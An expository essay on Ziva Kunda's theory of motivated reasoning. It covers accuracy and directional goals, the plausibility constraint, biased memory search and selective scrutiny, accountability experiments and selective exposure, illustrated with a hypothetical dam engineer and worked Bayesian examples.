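# Accuracy Goals, Directional Goals and Plausibility Constraints in Motivated Reasoning

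## What the theory claims and the ideas it uses

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which a person's wishes about the conclusion influence how they reach it. Much of the research on it uses terms from the social psychologist Ziva Kunda, who argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that wishes affect conclusions by directing ordinary thinking, and that people can move toward the conclusion they want only as far as the reasons available to them allow.

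Kunda's theory describes people whose motives change what they believe, not just what they report. Suppose an engineer will earn a bonus if a new dam opens on time, and the client asks her how likely the dam is to fail in its first ten years. A fair reading of her files gives 2 percent. If she reaches that figure but reports 0.5 percent to avoid delaying the opening, she is lying. If she reaches it but reports 5 percent, because a missed flaw could drown a village and an extra inspection would take only a week, she is being deliberately cautious. The theory describes only a third case, in which she works out 0.5 percent and believes it enough to buy a house below the dam, but would have reached a higher figure without the bonus.

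### Sincere bias, lying and caution

Researchers who study construction forecasts have had to distinguish forecasters who lie from those who believe their own numbers, because both produce the same optimistic forecasts. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, call the honest mistake delusion and the strategic one deception. Their account of the Sydney Opera House shows how much of an apparent forecasting error can be deception. The published budget was 7 million Australian dollars and the final bill was 102 million, an overrun of about 1,400 percent. Kim Utzon, the architect's son, told them that politicians had knowingly published about an eighth of the real budget, so the real overrun was nearer 100 percent. He may be biased, since his father took the blame, but if he is right, most of the gap came from deception and did not reflect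 what the politicians believed the building would cost.

*Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) makes the same division, treating optimism bias as self-deception and strategic misrepresentation as deliberate. Its rule of thumb is that self-deception explains less as political and organisational pressure rises. This makes it hard to infer motivated reasoning from wrong forecasts alone. The engineer's bonus could bias her judgment, or it could lead her to keep quiet about what she really believes, and a low figure is consistent with both.

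Deliberate caution can be confused with motivated reasoning because it also produces numbers that are off in a predictable direction. In statistics, a biased estimate is one that misses the truth in the same direction on average, and Hahn and Harris (2014) point out that statisticians have worked out when such an estimate might be desirable. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, also notes that not every bias breaks a norm of good reasoning. The cautious engineer reports 5 percent but still believes 2 percent. She chose the higher number because she decided which mistake would be worse, and if she says so, the client can adjust for it. Asking the believer what she really thinks would not correct her 0.5 percent, because that is what she believes.

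People can come to believe their own lies. In many experiments that Kunda reviews, people who freely agreed to say something they did not believe tended to shift their attitudes towards what they had said. An engineer who defends a figure of 0.5 percent at enough meetings may come to believe it.

An error can also be sincere without being motivated. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors use "delusion" to cover many errors that involve no wish for a particular result. In one experiment they describe, experienced estate agents valued a house after visiting it and reading a ten-page booklet about it. The booklets differed only in the listing price, which the experimenters had raised or lowered by as much as 11 percent. The agents' valuations followed the listing price, and they kept denying this even after they heard the results. They had no evident reason to want a high or a low answer. They had started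 from the listing price and failed to move far enough away from it, which psychologists call anchoring. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, distinguish between biases caused by faulty thinking and those caused by wanting a particular result.

### What Kunda set out to explain

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists assumed that people's wishes influence their beliefs. In *Motivated Thinking*, Molden and Higgins trace this assumption from Freud's 1905 clinical theories into early social psychology and the study of personality and even perception. A standard piece of evidence came from research on attribution, or how people explain outcomes. People who did well on a test of an important ability tended to credit their own talent, while people who did badly tended to blame luck. The obvious explanation was that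 they wanted to think well of themselves.

In the 1970s critics offered another explanation that fitted the findings just as well, which was that people were drawing plain inferences from what they already believed. For example, a student who has passed every exam so far has good grounds to expect another pass. If she fails, bad luck is a sensible guess given her record, whether or not she wants to believe it. The critics argued that they could explain every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning this way, so psychology did not need wishes as an extra cause. Defenders of motivation could also explain the same studies in their own terms, and by the early 1980s some theorists had concluded that no experiment could settle the matter.

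Kunda thought that the quarrel had lasted so long partly because researchers had neglected how a person gets from wanting something to believing it. She proposed, as several others had begun to do in the 1980s, that wishes affect beliefs through the same processes that the critics had pointed to. People remember things, form hypotheses, weigh evidence and apply rules of thumb whether or not they care about the answer. When they do care, what they want to believe affects which memories, hypotheses and rules they use.

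Kunda considered a minimal version of this, in which the wish affects only which question a person asks. The engineer asks herself "Is this dam safe?" rather than "Is this dam dangerous?" People tend to test a hypothesis by looking for instances that fit it, even when they don't care about the result, so her question leads her to reassuring evidence, when the other would have led her to alarming evidence. In this version, the motive causes the bias, and the person's existing beliefs and rules determine its size. Kunda left open whether the wish has further effects, such as making someone keep asking questions ("Is the gauge faulty? Was the inspector careless?") until one gets an answer that suits them.

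If wishes and expectations shape reasoning through the same cognitive processes, as the theory proposes, they have similar effects. Researchers therefore still dispute whether a given finding shows the influence of a wish or only a difference in prior belief.

### Goals and stakes

Kunda defines motivation as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task". She distinguishes accuracy goals from directional goals. An accuracy goal is the wish to reach a correct conclusion, whatever it turns out to be, and it leads people to use the beliefs and methods they consider most appropriate to the problem. A directional goal is the wish to reach one particular conclusion, and it leads people to use the beliefs and methods most likely to produce it. Reasoning with either goal is motivated under this definition, but "motivated reasoning" usually means the directional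 kind, as it does here unless accuracy goals are named.

A stake is anything the estimator gains or loses by what she concludes, such as money, standing, identity or peace of mind. Stakes can create either goal. The bonus gives the engineer a directional goal because it pays for one answer. If she would lose her licence for any badly wrong figure, too high or too low, she would have an accuracy goal. Experimenters create accuracy goals in much this way, by making the consequences of a wrong judgment worse without making any one conclusion more attractive. Real jobs often create both goals at once.

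Thomas (2024), in *Innovations in Dam Safety Risk Analysis*, found that several US federal agencies define a stake narrowly in their guidance documents. They recognise motivational bias only where an estimator has a vested interest, such as the prospect of paid repair work at the dam under review. That interest pushes the estimate of danger up, whereas the invented engineer's bonus pushes it down. Thomas then surveyed people in the industry and concluded that other motivational effects probably influence their estimates as well. A survey of this kind can provide evidence that such effects are likely, but it can't measure how many percentage points they shift an estimate.

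### Three mechanisms and the plausibility constraint

Kunda says that people come to believe what they wish were true through biased strategies for "accessing, constructing, and evaluating beliefs". This process is easier to follow as three mechanisms, which only partly match her three verbs.

Biased search means looking in memory or in the world mainly for material that supports the desired conclusion, or ending the search once such material turns up. The engineer thinks first of the dams of this design that have stood for forty years, reads the reports on those, and closes the file. Biased search is somewhat broader than Kunda's "accessing", since she wrote chiefly about searches through memory and mostly left aside studies of which information people choose to look at. Stopping early is closer to Arie Kruglanski's model, in which a person's goals determine when a line of thought freezes.

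"Constructing" means combining the material found by the search into a new belief. The engineer reasons that the old dams stood on similar rock and that the present contractor is better than theirs was, and concludes that this design is unusually well suited to this valley. She built that belief from parts that are each true, rather than retrieving it from memory. Kunda's example is a person who hopes to do well at university and works out a theory of why people with just his traits succeed there. The list needs no separate mechanism for construction, since the new belief is biased by the material used to build it.

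Selective scrutiny, Kunda's "evaluating", means checking unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence. For example, an engineer who hopes a dam is safe asks when anyone last calibrated a gauge that shows high water pressure under it, but writes down a normal reading from a gauge of the same age without asking.

The last mechanism concerns inferential rules, which are procedures for getting from evidence to a conclusion. Examples include starting from the base rate, here the share of comparable dams that have failed, and distrusting small samples. Most educated people know several rules but apply them unevenly, so their wishes can influence which one comes to mind. The engineer starts from the base rate if comparable dams have rarely failed, but if they have failed often, she reasons from the details of this dam on the grounds that every dam is unique. Kunda treats rules as knowledge of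 how to do something, which people retrieve from memory much as they retrieve facts. Choosing a rule is therefore a kind of accessing, and using it is a kind of evaluating. For example, someone who dismisses an unwelcome study because its sample was small is using a rule to scrutinise evidence selectively.

In this theory, people cannot believe whatever they want. Kunda claims that a person who wants a conclusion tries to be rational and to construct a justification "that would persuade a dispassionate observer". If she cannot, she gives the conclusion up. The plausibility constraint is the limit that this need for a reasonable-looking justification sets on a desired conclusion. In the many kinds of experiment Kunda cites as evidence, wishes typically shifted people's judgments without overturning them. Because the observer is imaginary, the engineer's own knowledge of dams and of what counts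 as a decent argument limits her in practice. The same wish may therefore shift an expert's beliefs less than an ignorant person's, or more if expertise supplies more excuses.

How much the plausibility constraint limits people's conclusions should also depend on whether the evidence is scarce or ambiguous, two conditions that often occur together. Evidence is scarce when there is little of it, as when only four dams of a design exist. It is ambiguous when people can reasonably interpret it in more than one way, even when there is a lot of it. For example, ten thousand pressure readings can be ambiguous if experts disagree about what pressure means in the type of rock where they were taken.

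Because the engineer needed a justification, looked for reasons and found some, she believes she reached her conclusion through a fair inquiry. Kunda calls this the illusion of objectivity, a phrase she borrows from the psychologists Tom Pyszczynski and Jeff Greenberg. The engineer does not notice that she drew on only part of what she knows, or that she might have built an equally sober case for delay if she had been offered a bonus for finding faults. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that people see others as more prone than themselves to a range of biases, including motivational ones. So an estimator's sincere denial that money influenced her figure is weak evidence that it didn't.

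### Bayes' rule in odds form

Measuring how far a wish has shifted a person's estimate requires a standard for what the estimate should have been, and Bayes' rule provides one. The rule starts from a prior, which is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing new evidence, and it is simplest when probabilities are converted to odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20 percent gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability.

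The evidence enters through the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then

odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds form of Bayes' rule follows from the usual form. In the usual form, the probability of a claim given the evidence equals the claim's prior probability times the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. The probability that the claim is false has a matching equation with the same denominator, so dividing the first equation by the second cancels the overall probability of the evidence.

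Suppose that 20 percent of dams like the engineer's have a defect in the foundation, and that a high pressure reading occurs at 60 percent of the defective dams and 15 percent of the sound ones. The likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 4 gives even odds, so after a high reading she should put the chance of a defect at 50 percent. A count of 100 such dams gives the same answer, since 12 of the 20 defective dams and 12 of the 80 sound ones would have a high reading. A second warning sign with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the odds to 3 to 1, or 75 percent, provided that the two signs are independent among defective dams and among sound ones.

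Each mechanism can affect a different part of this calculation. Selective scrutiny changes the likelihood ratio. If the engineer persuades herself that new gauges often read high, and that 30 percent of sound dams would show such a reading, the ratio drops from 4 to 2 and her estimate from 50 percent to 33 percent. Biased search can keep the reading out of the calculation, which leaves her estimate at 20 percent. A convenient inferential rule can change the starting point. If she sets aside the record of comparable dams because hers is special, and starts at 5 percent, the same reading, with a ratio of 4, raises her estimate only to about 17 percent. A colleague with no bonus who started at 5 percent because of what he had seen on other sites would reach the same estimate.

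## What the wish to be accurate changes, and when it fails

Psychologists give people an accuracy goal without a directional one by telling them that someone will evaluate their judgments, that they will have to justify them, or that their judgments will affect another person's life. If these subjects then show less of a well-known bias than people who expect no consequences, the experimenters infer that the subjects reasoned more carefully.

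### Raising the cost of a mistake

In *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, Kruglanski and Freund (1983) applied this method to three biases in experiments with 200 high school students and 144 female trainee teachers of Ashkenazi or Sephardi origin. They suspected that the biases shared a cause they called epistemic freezing, in which a person settles on a judgment and becomes less aware of other explanations and of conflicting evidence. They predicted that time pressure would increase freezing and that fear of a bad evaluation would reduce it.

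Kunda reports that the results fitted the predictions. Subjects with an accuracy goal were less swayed by their first impressions of a person (the primacy effect), relied less on ethnic stereotypes when grading essays, and anchored less when estimating probabilities. Time pressure made the biases worse. Freund, Kruglanski and Shpitzajzen (1985), in *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*, confirmed the pattern in three more experiments. In some of them, a mistake would have had bad consequences for the person being judged.

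In 1983 the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied accountability, the pressure to justify one's views to others, by giving subjects the evidence in a simulated murder trial. Those who expected to justify their verdicts remembered the evidence better, and the order in which they had read it no longer swayed their judgments of guilt.

Another possible explanation for these findings is that people who expect questions simply give moderate answers, which are easier to defend and can look unbiased. Tetlock tested this in a 1985 experiment. Subjects inferred a writer's attitudes from an essay, knowing whether the writer had had much choice about what to argue. People tend to infer too much from such essays even when the writer had little choice, a mistake known as the fundamental attribution error. Accountable subjects drew weaker conclusions than the others when the writer had had little choice,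 but not when the writer had chosen freely. Hedging alone would have weakened their conclusions in both cases.

In both of Tetlock's experiments, accountability reduced the bias only if subjects learned of it before they saw the evidence. Telling them afterwards, but before they gave their judgments, had no effect. If subjects had merely wanted to look careful, a late warning should have worked as well as an early one, because they could still have chosen a safer answer. The late warning's failure suggests that the early one changed how subjects took in the evidence. A subject who decided on page one that the defendant was guilty had already read the remaining pages with that in mind when the late warning came. If the same is true of engineers, a client who mentions the review panel only after the engineer has read the files is probably too late, unless the engineer rereads them.

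More direct evidence comes from what people write down while they think. In a 1987 experiment that Kunda reviews, Tetlock and Kim showed subjects other people's answers to a personality test, then asked them to describe those people and predict their answers to further questions. Accountable subjects, who expected to have to justify their judgments, considered more alternatives and drew more connections between traits. They also made more accurate predictions and were less overconfident about them.

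Accountability does not always create an accuracy goal, however. According to Tetlock and Boettger's *Accountability* (1989), people who don't know what their audience thinks often criticise their own views in advance, because they have to prepare for objections from any side. If they do know, they can simply agree with the audience. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) predicted that people would take this easier course if they had not already committed themselves to a position. A third response, which the paper called bolstering, is to defend a position already taken.

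An audience with known views can give people a directional goal. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy, in which the subjects were staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise either the most accurate information or whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to. An engineer who has to justify her figure to a client who wants the dam open has much the same incentive as one with a bonus.

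### When trying harder does not help

People who try to be accurate sometimes remain as biased as before, even when they have no preferred answer. Kunda argues that an accuracy goal reduces a bias only if people know a better way of reasoning, regard it as better and can call it to mind. She suspects that these conditions fail for the biases that have persisted despite incentives and appeals to be accurate. One is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Another is neglecting sample size. People who have never learned why small samples mislead can't correct this error by caring more about accuracy. Hindsight bias, the feeling that whatever happened was bound to happen, also persisted when experimenters urged people to resist it, but it decreased when they asked people to explain how things might have turned out differently.

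If people believe that a bad method is the best one, an accuracy goal could make them use it more. Tetlock and Boettger looked for a case like this in the dilution effect, the tendency to make less extreme predictions when useful evidence is mixed with irrelevant facts. They asked 160 undergraduates to predict a student's grades and to judge how likely it was that a psychotherapy patient was a child abuser. Before reading anything, half learned that they would have to discuss their impressions in a recorded interview, and the rest learned that their answers were confidential.

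Some students read only that Robert studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Others also read that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, that friends thought him honest, and that he had never dated anyone for longer than two months. At least 80 percent of a separate group had judged each extra fact useless for predicting grades. In Bayes' rule, each has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it should not change the odds. The other versions added facts that supported or contradicted the first clue. David's case followed the same plan.

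The experimenters told the students to answer with an average value if they had no useful information. The average was a grade of 3.0 for Robert and the midpoint of an 11-point scale for David. The table shows the mean distance between the students' predictions and that average, so a larger number means a more extreme prediction.

| Evidence given | Grades: not accountable | Grades: accountable | Abuse: not accountable | Abuse: accountable |
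|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful clues only | 0.58 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| With irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| With supporting facts | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |
| With contradictory facts | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

For the grades, irrelevant facts cut the distance by about 45 percent when students were not accountable and by about 82 percent when they were. For David, the figures were 38 and 82 percent. When they had only the useful clues, accountable students made predictions no more moderate than the others', and when further facts supported those clues, their predictions were more extreme, so they were not just hedging. They responded more strongly to almost everything they read, useful or not.

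Their notes show how hard they worked on the irrelevant facts. One student took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another decided that his cheerfulness meant he was superficial. A third thought that anyone who played sports must have plenty of energy, which would help him study. Tetlock and Boettger scored the complexity of the notes on a seven-point scale. Among students who had read the irrelevant facts about Robert, the accountable ones averaged 2.10 and the others 1.50. Students with more complex notes also made more moderate predictions from the diluted evidence, but much of the difference between the accountable students and the others remained after the researchers controlled for complexity.

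The students may not have been making a mistake. Tetlock and Boettger point out that people rarely bring up irrelevant facts in ordinary conversation. A student who reads about Robert's tennis may reasonably suppose that the experimenters included it for a reason, and a student who expects an interview has more cause to find out what that reason was. But people also overreact to irrelevant information in laboratory tasks with marbles and urns, where the right answer is well defined, so trust in the experimenters is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

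Accountability may affect professionals differently. According to *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (2006), earlier studies found that auditors also give too little weight to useful evidence when it comes with irrelevant evidence, but that accountability did not change the size of this effect. Auditors are always accountable in their work, so adding a little more accountability in an experiment may make no difference.

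Accountability can fail in other ways too. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) lists studies in which it made people more defensive, more willing to put more resources into a failing course of action, and more averse to risk and ambiguity. Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, reviewed the research and rejected any simple rule about whether accountability improves judgment. They proposed that several factors together determine whether it reduces a bias, leaves it unchanged or makes it worse.

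### Wanting the truth and wanting a particular answer

Most of these experiments gave people no reason to prefer one answer. People making real judgments often do prefer one while also wanting to be right. The common assumption in 1990 was that a strong accuracy goal would weaken the effect of a directional one, but Kunda suspected that it would often strengthen that effect. Someone who would suffer badly if a cherished belief turned out to be false has more reason to make sure she can justify it, and thinking harder may give her better justifications.

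Kunda suggests that people in some experiments had both an accuracy goal, which made them pay more attention, and a directional goal, which biased their judgments. In a 1976 experiment by Berscheid and colleagues, subjects watched a recorded discussion among three people, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to that person, remembered more about them, rated their character more favourably, and were more confident in those ratings. In a 1987 study by Neuberg and Fiske, people whose reward depended on a partner's performance spent longer on the partner's self-description and liked the partner better, provided that the description did not contradict their expectations.

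This shows that careful attention and bias can occur together, but it doesn't show that the attention increased the bias. Neither experiment varied the two goals separately. Berscheid and colleagues also found that the extra attention did not explain the more favourable ratings, which counts against the mechanism Kunda had in mind. The dilution effect supports her only in part. It is evidence that harder thinking can make a judgment worse, but the students had no reason to want Robert to get average grades.

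A proper test would vary both goals at once. Some engineers would get a bonus for early opening and others would not, and within each group some would face a heavy penalty for a wrong estimate. If Kunda is right, the bonus should lower estimates more among the engineers who face the penalty. Kunda wrote in 1990 that no one had seriously attempted such a test.

The outcome should depend on how people use the extra effort. An engineer who spends another day on the files and gives the alarming and reassuring reports equal time will probably move towards the fair figure of 2 percent. If she spends the day finding an answer to each alarming report, she may become surer of 0.5 percent. Kunda's conjecture requires that people who want a particular conclusion tend to use the extra effort to answer unwelcome evidence, even when being wrong would hurt them.

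Experiments that pay people for accuracy mostly point against Kunda's conjecture. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Zimmermann (2020) gave people feedback on an intelligence test and measured their beliefs about their performance either soon afterwards or a month later. Good news had a lasting effect. Bad news lowered people's opinion of themselves at first, but the effect faded, and Zimmermann found evidence that people recalled the two kinds of feedback differently. Incentives for accurate beliefs reduced the influence of motivated reasoning, whereas on Kunda's conjecture they could have led people to build a better case for thinking themselves clever.

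Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, found a similar effect in politics. In four experiments with 3,364 Americans, they asked people to judge whether political headlines were true and paid some of them for correct answers. The payments reduced partisan bias by about 30 percent, mainly because people were more willing to accept true headlines that favoured the other party. When they instead paid people to pick out headlines that their political allies would like, accuracy fell.

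It is unclear how much of that 30 percent was a change in belief. A Republican who suspects that an embarrassing headline is true may call it false out of loyalty, then answer honestly when paid to be accurate. In that case the payment changed what he reported, and his unpaid answers overstated his motivated reasoning. Rathje and colleagues also found that an appeal to accuracy without payment helped. That is harder to explain as people giving their honest opinion only for money, although an appeal might also persuade them to stop answering out of loyalty.

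Liu and Wang, in *The Malleability of Motivated Beliefs*, studied students who had much more at stake. The students had to estimate their entrance exam scores before the results came out, then choose schools based on those estimates. A student who guesses too high may apply to schools that won't take her, and one who guesses too low may settle for a worse school than she could have had. The students remembered their past scores as better than they were, and the error was larger for those who had done badly. Yet their estimates of their entrance exam scores were accurate even though they relied on these memories to make them, so something must have offset the bias. This is evidence against Kunda's conjecture from outside the laboratory, but it is weaker than an experiment would give, because recalling an old score and predicting a new one differ in more than the stakes.

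All three studies used questions whose answers could be checked immediately or fairly soon. If a payment depends on the right answer, a clever justification for the wrong one earns nothing. The engineer's question is harder to check, since the dam may stand for ten years whether its chance of failing was 0.5 percent or 5 percent. A payment for accuracy would also leave her bonus in place. Until the dam fails or the ten years are up, other people can judge her only by how well she defends her figure. Kunda's conjecture is more plausible under those conditions, because working on a better justification benefits her.

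## Searching for reasons that support the desired conclusion

The engineer has to find reasons for her figure of 0.5 percent before she can defend it, even to herself. On Kunda's account, she asks herself whether the dam is safe, searches her memory for cases that suggest it is, builds new beliefs from what she finds, and stops once she has enough to justify the conclusion. This search can bias her even if everything she remembers is true and she weighs it all fairly.

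### Looking for cases that fit

Testing a hypothesis by looking for instances that fit it is called the positive test strategy, and it often works well. If the engineer wonders whether dams of a certain design are safe and looks up every dam of that design, she will find any that have failed.

The strategy misleads people when the evidence is mixed and they pick out the instances that match the question. In a 1979 experiment by Snyder and Cantor, subjects read a detailed account of a person's behaviour. Several days later, the experimenters asked some of them whether this person would suit a job that called for an extravert, and others whether the person would suit a job for an introvert. Before answering, the subjects reported every fact they thought relevant. They recalled more facts suggesting that the person suited the job they had been asked about, and judged the person better suited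 to it than the other group did. They had no apparent reason to want the person to get either job. Sanitioso found the same in 1989 when he asked people about themselves. Those asked whether they were extraverted recalled more evidence of their own extraversion, and judged themselves more extraverted, than those asked whether they were introverted.

People seldom seem to look for reasons against the conclusion they want unless someone tells them to. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people answer general knowledge questions and say how confident they were. Asking them why their answers might be wrong lowered their confidence, but asking why their answers were right made no difference, presumably because they had already thought of some reasons.

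Kunda drew on these results for the minimal version of her theory, in which a motive only determines which question people ask themselves. She conceded that this version could explain every example of directional reasoning she had reviewed, but she thought a motive might also make people search harder for supporting evidence or suppress opposing evidence.

The two versions predict different things about the engineer. If her bonus only makes her ask "Is this dam safe?", a colleague with no bonus whose manager asks him that question should be as biased as she is. Having her list the ways the dam could fail should also remove most of her bias. If the bonus keeps influencing her after she asks the question, she should remain more biased than her colleague, and she may start looking for counterarguments as soon as she has listed the dangers. An experiment could distinguish the two versions by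 asking everyone the same question and varying only what they want. Thirty-five years after Kunda's paper, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, still list the cognitive processes behind biased judgments as one of the field's three open questions.

### Remembering oneself as outgoing or shy

The most direct evidence that wishes affect the search itself comes from experiments by Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong (1990). They adapted a method from an earlier study in which Kunda and Sanitioso had students explain why either extraversion or introversion would lead to academic success. The students then saw themselves as having more of the trait they had linked to success, presumably because they wanted to have it.

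In one of the 1990 experiments, the researchers led some subjects to see extraversion as desirable and others to see introversion as desirable. They then asked all the subjects to list memories of their own behaviour that showed how introverted or extraverted they were. Compared with subjects who wanted to be extraverted, those who wanted to be introverted were more likely to list an introverted memory first and listed more introverted memories overall.

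A second experiment measured how quickly people could produce introverted and extraverted memories. Those who had learned to see introversion as desirable produced introverted memories faster, and extraverted ones more slowly, than those who had learned to see extraversion as desirable.

In another experiment, the researchers selected people who were already clearly extraverted or introverted. Both groups described themselves as more extraverted when they believed that extraversion was beneficial than when they believed that introversion was. But in every condition, the extraverts rated themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did. One would expect this if people answer by consulting real memories. An extravert who looks for memories of being shy will find a few, but she has far more memories of being outgoing, and some of those come to mind too.

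These experiments also bear on a disagreement between Kunda and Kruglanski. In Kruglanski's model, people with different goals follow essentially the same line of thought but stop at different points. Two engineers might read the same files in the same order, but the one who wants the dam to open stops after the third reassuring report while the other reads on. Kunda allowed for this, but she thought that goals could also lead people directly to different beliefs, so that the two engineers would open different files first. The memory lists support her view, since the subjects' goals affected even the first memory they wrote down. The response times also support it, because stopping early cannot explain why some people are faster to find an introverted memory when an experimenter asks for one.

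Neither result proves that subjects' wishes influenced their recall. Subjects may have listed flattering memories to make a good impression, although it is hard to see how that would change how quickly they remembered things. Strong feelings could have slowed some responses, but that would not explain why subjects listed more memories of one kind. Kunda argued that a biased memory search was the best single explanation of both findings, but admitted that the case was "by no means ironclad".

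Alternatively, people who have just been thinking about introversion may have introverted memories on their minds regardless of what they want. An experiment by Markus and Kunda (1986) makes this less likely as a general explanation. They made subjects feel either extremely unusual or extremely ordinary, both of which people disliked. Subjects then became relatively quick to agree that words meaning the opposite of how they had been made to feel described them. If having an idea in mind were enough, those made to feel unusual should have been quicker to accept words about being unusual.

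### Building a past to match

A biased search can also lead people to form new beliefs. Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg (1989) found that the common tendency to see oneself as above average was stronger for traits that people can define in several ways. Someone who cries at films and someone who remembers every birthday can each claim to be unusually sensitive by defining sensitivity by what they already do. The tendency weakened when the experimenters supplied specific definitions.

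People may reconstruct their memories of their own behavior in a similar way. Ross, McFarland and Fletcher (1981) persuaded some subjects that brushing their teeth was bad for their health and others that it was good. The first group reported having recently brushed less often than the second. On Kunda's theory, they wanted to believe that their habits were healthy, so they searched their memories for evidence that they were.

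But the subjects could have given the same answers without being motivated to reach a particular conclusion. Few people keep count of how often they brush their teeth, so they have to estimate it. Someone who now thinks poorly of brushing, and doesn't realise that her opinion has changed, may infer from that opinion that she probably doesn't brush much. Kunda found this explanation plausible because the researchers had taken care to hide the change of attitude from the subjects. They asked about past behaviour in what appeared to be a separate study, and never asked the subjects what they thought of brushing. Kunda found the explanation less plausible for a 1989 experiment on caffeine, in which she and B. R. Sherman got a similar result without trying to hide the change.

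Researchers who study memory for selfish behaviour face the same difficulty. PsyPost's *Selfish people misremember their actions and think they were more generous* describes five experiments with 3,190 participants. In the first, people divided money between themselves and anonymous strangers, answered some other questions, and then tried to recall how much they had given, with a bonus for getting it right. Selfish people remembered giving more than they had. The researchers recognised that this might be an ordinary inference, since people who are usually fair and can't remember exactly what they gave could reasonably guess that they had been fair. They therefore predicted that only people who had broken their own standard of fairness would misremember, because the others had nothing uncomfortable to forget.

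Prati and Saucet point out that recalling desirable information more accurately than undesirable information is not in itself evidence of motivated recall. The experiments by Sanitioso and his colleagues are stronger in this respect because the experimenters decided at random which trait would be attractive, so the two groups should have started with similar memories.

### Stopping while ahead

A search that finds evidence for both sides equally can still produce a biased conclusion if the searcher chooses when to stop. Suppose that each consideration about the dam is equally likely to favour safety or danger, and that the engineer will examine up to five. She takes them as they come and counts each one fairly, but stops as soon as the favourable ones outnumber the unfavourable ones.

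Half the time, the first consideration is favourable and she stops there. If it is unfavourable, she can pull ahead at the third by finding two favourable ones in a row, which adds a chance of 1/2 × 1/4, or 1/8. To pull ahead only at the fifth, she must get one of two sequences. Either two unfavourable considerations come first and three favourable ones follow, or the first four alternate, beginning with an unfavourable one, and the fifth is favourable. Each has a chance of 1/32, so together they add 1/16. The total is

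1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 11/16, or about 69 percent.

If she always examined all five, favourable considerations would outnumber unfavourable ones 50 percent of the time. A colleague who hoped to find a danger, and stopped as soon as the unfavourable considerations were ahead, would conclude against the dam 69 percent of the time using the same files.

Being willing to search for longer makes this worse. If she will examine up to 21 considerations, she will finish with a favourable lead 83 percent of the time, because she has more chances to recover from a bad start. A biased memory adds to the effect. If 60 percent of what comes to mind is favourable, examining all five considerations gives a favourable majority 68 percent of the time, and stopping while ahead raises this to 81 percent.

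Her favourable results are weak, which limits how far they should move her estimate. She never finishes more than one ahead, but when a search goes badly she ends an average of 2.2 behind. If every consideration has a likelihood ratio of 2 in one direction or the other, a lead of one doubles the odds that the dam is safe, while finishing three behind divides them by eight. If she applied Bayes' rule to everything she had seen, the many small gains and the fewer large losses would balance, giving an average lead of zero over many dams. The bias comes from treating a lead of one as conclusive. Her client is in a worse position if he hears only that the evidence favours safety and assumes that she read the whole file.

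### Choosing what to read

People search for supporting reasons in what they read as well as in memory, and psychologists have studied how people choose what to read since the 1950s. In a typical experiment, subjects state an opinion or make a decision, such as whether a defendant in a mock trial is guilty. They then choose from a list of article titles or summaries, half of which support their position. Researchers call it a congeniality bias when subjects pick more supporting than opposing articles. Adams (1961), for example, asked mothers whether heredity or environment mattered more in a child's development, then offered them a speech on either side. Most chose the speech they already agreed with.

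Other experiments did not find the bias. Freedman and Sears concluded in 1965 that laboratory studies were as likely to contradict it as to confirm it. They argued that people hear mostly congenial views in daily life because those views predominate around them. For example, an engineer whose office shelves hold mainly reports by the dam's designers will read reassuring material whether or not she has a bonus. Reviewers in the 1980s were more favourable to the idea and argued that the bias appears only under some conditions.

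*Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined the studies in a meta-analysis. It covered 91 studies with about 8,000 participants, according to LeCompte's *Overview of Confirmation Bias*. People preferred information that agreed with their views by an average of 0.36 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and by 0.46 on political issues. LeCompte writes that this made people almost twice as likely to choose supporting as opposing information. Dolores Albarracín described the same result more positively, telling the Illinois News Bureau that people are willing to seek out the other side close to one time in three.

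The bias varies a good deal around this average. Hart and colleagues found that it was weaker among people who were confident in their views or had just read something that supported them. It was stronger among closed-minded people and on matters that touched people's values. In one experiment they describe, subjects decided whether to renew a store manager's contract. Those who then had to read arguments against their decision showed a stronger preference for supporting material afterwards than those who had read arguments for it. An alarming report could similarly lead the engineer to look for reassurance. LeCompte reports that defensiveness accounted for 13 percent of the variation in the bias and the desire for accuracy for 7 or 8 percent, which leaves most of it unexplained.

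Most of this research concerns information that supports what people already believe, which may not be what they want to be true. A pessimistic engineer could believe that her dam is dangerous and wish that it weren't. *When freedom of choice leads to bias*, an experiment on health information, offers some evidence about such cases. It tentatively concludes that people given reason to fear for their health tended to choose reassuring information, and that this preference may have overridden any wish to defend their own opinion where the two conflicted. If the result holds up, it is better evidence for the influence of wishes than an ordinary congeniality bias is, because people's wishes and beliefs favored different articles.

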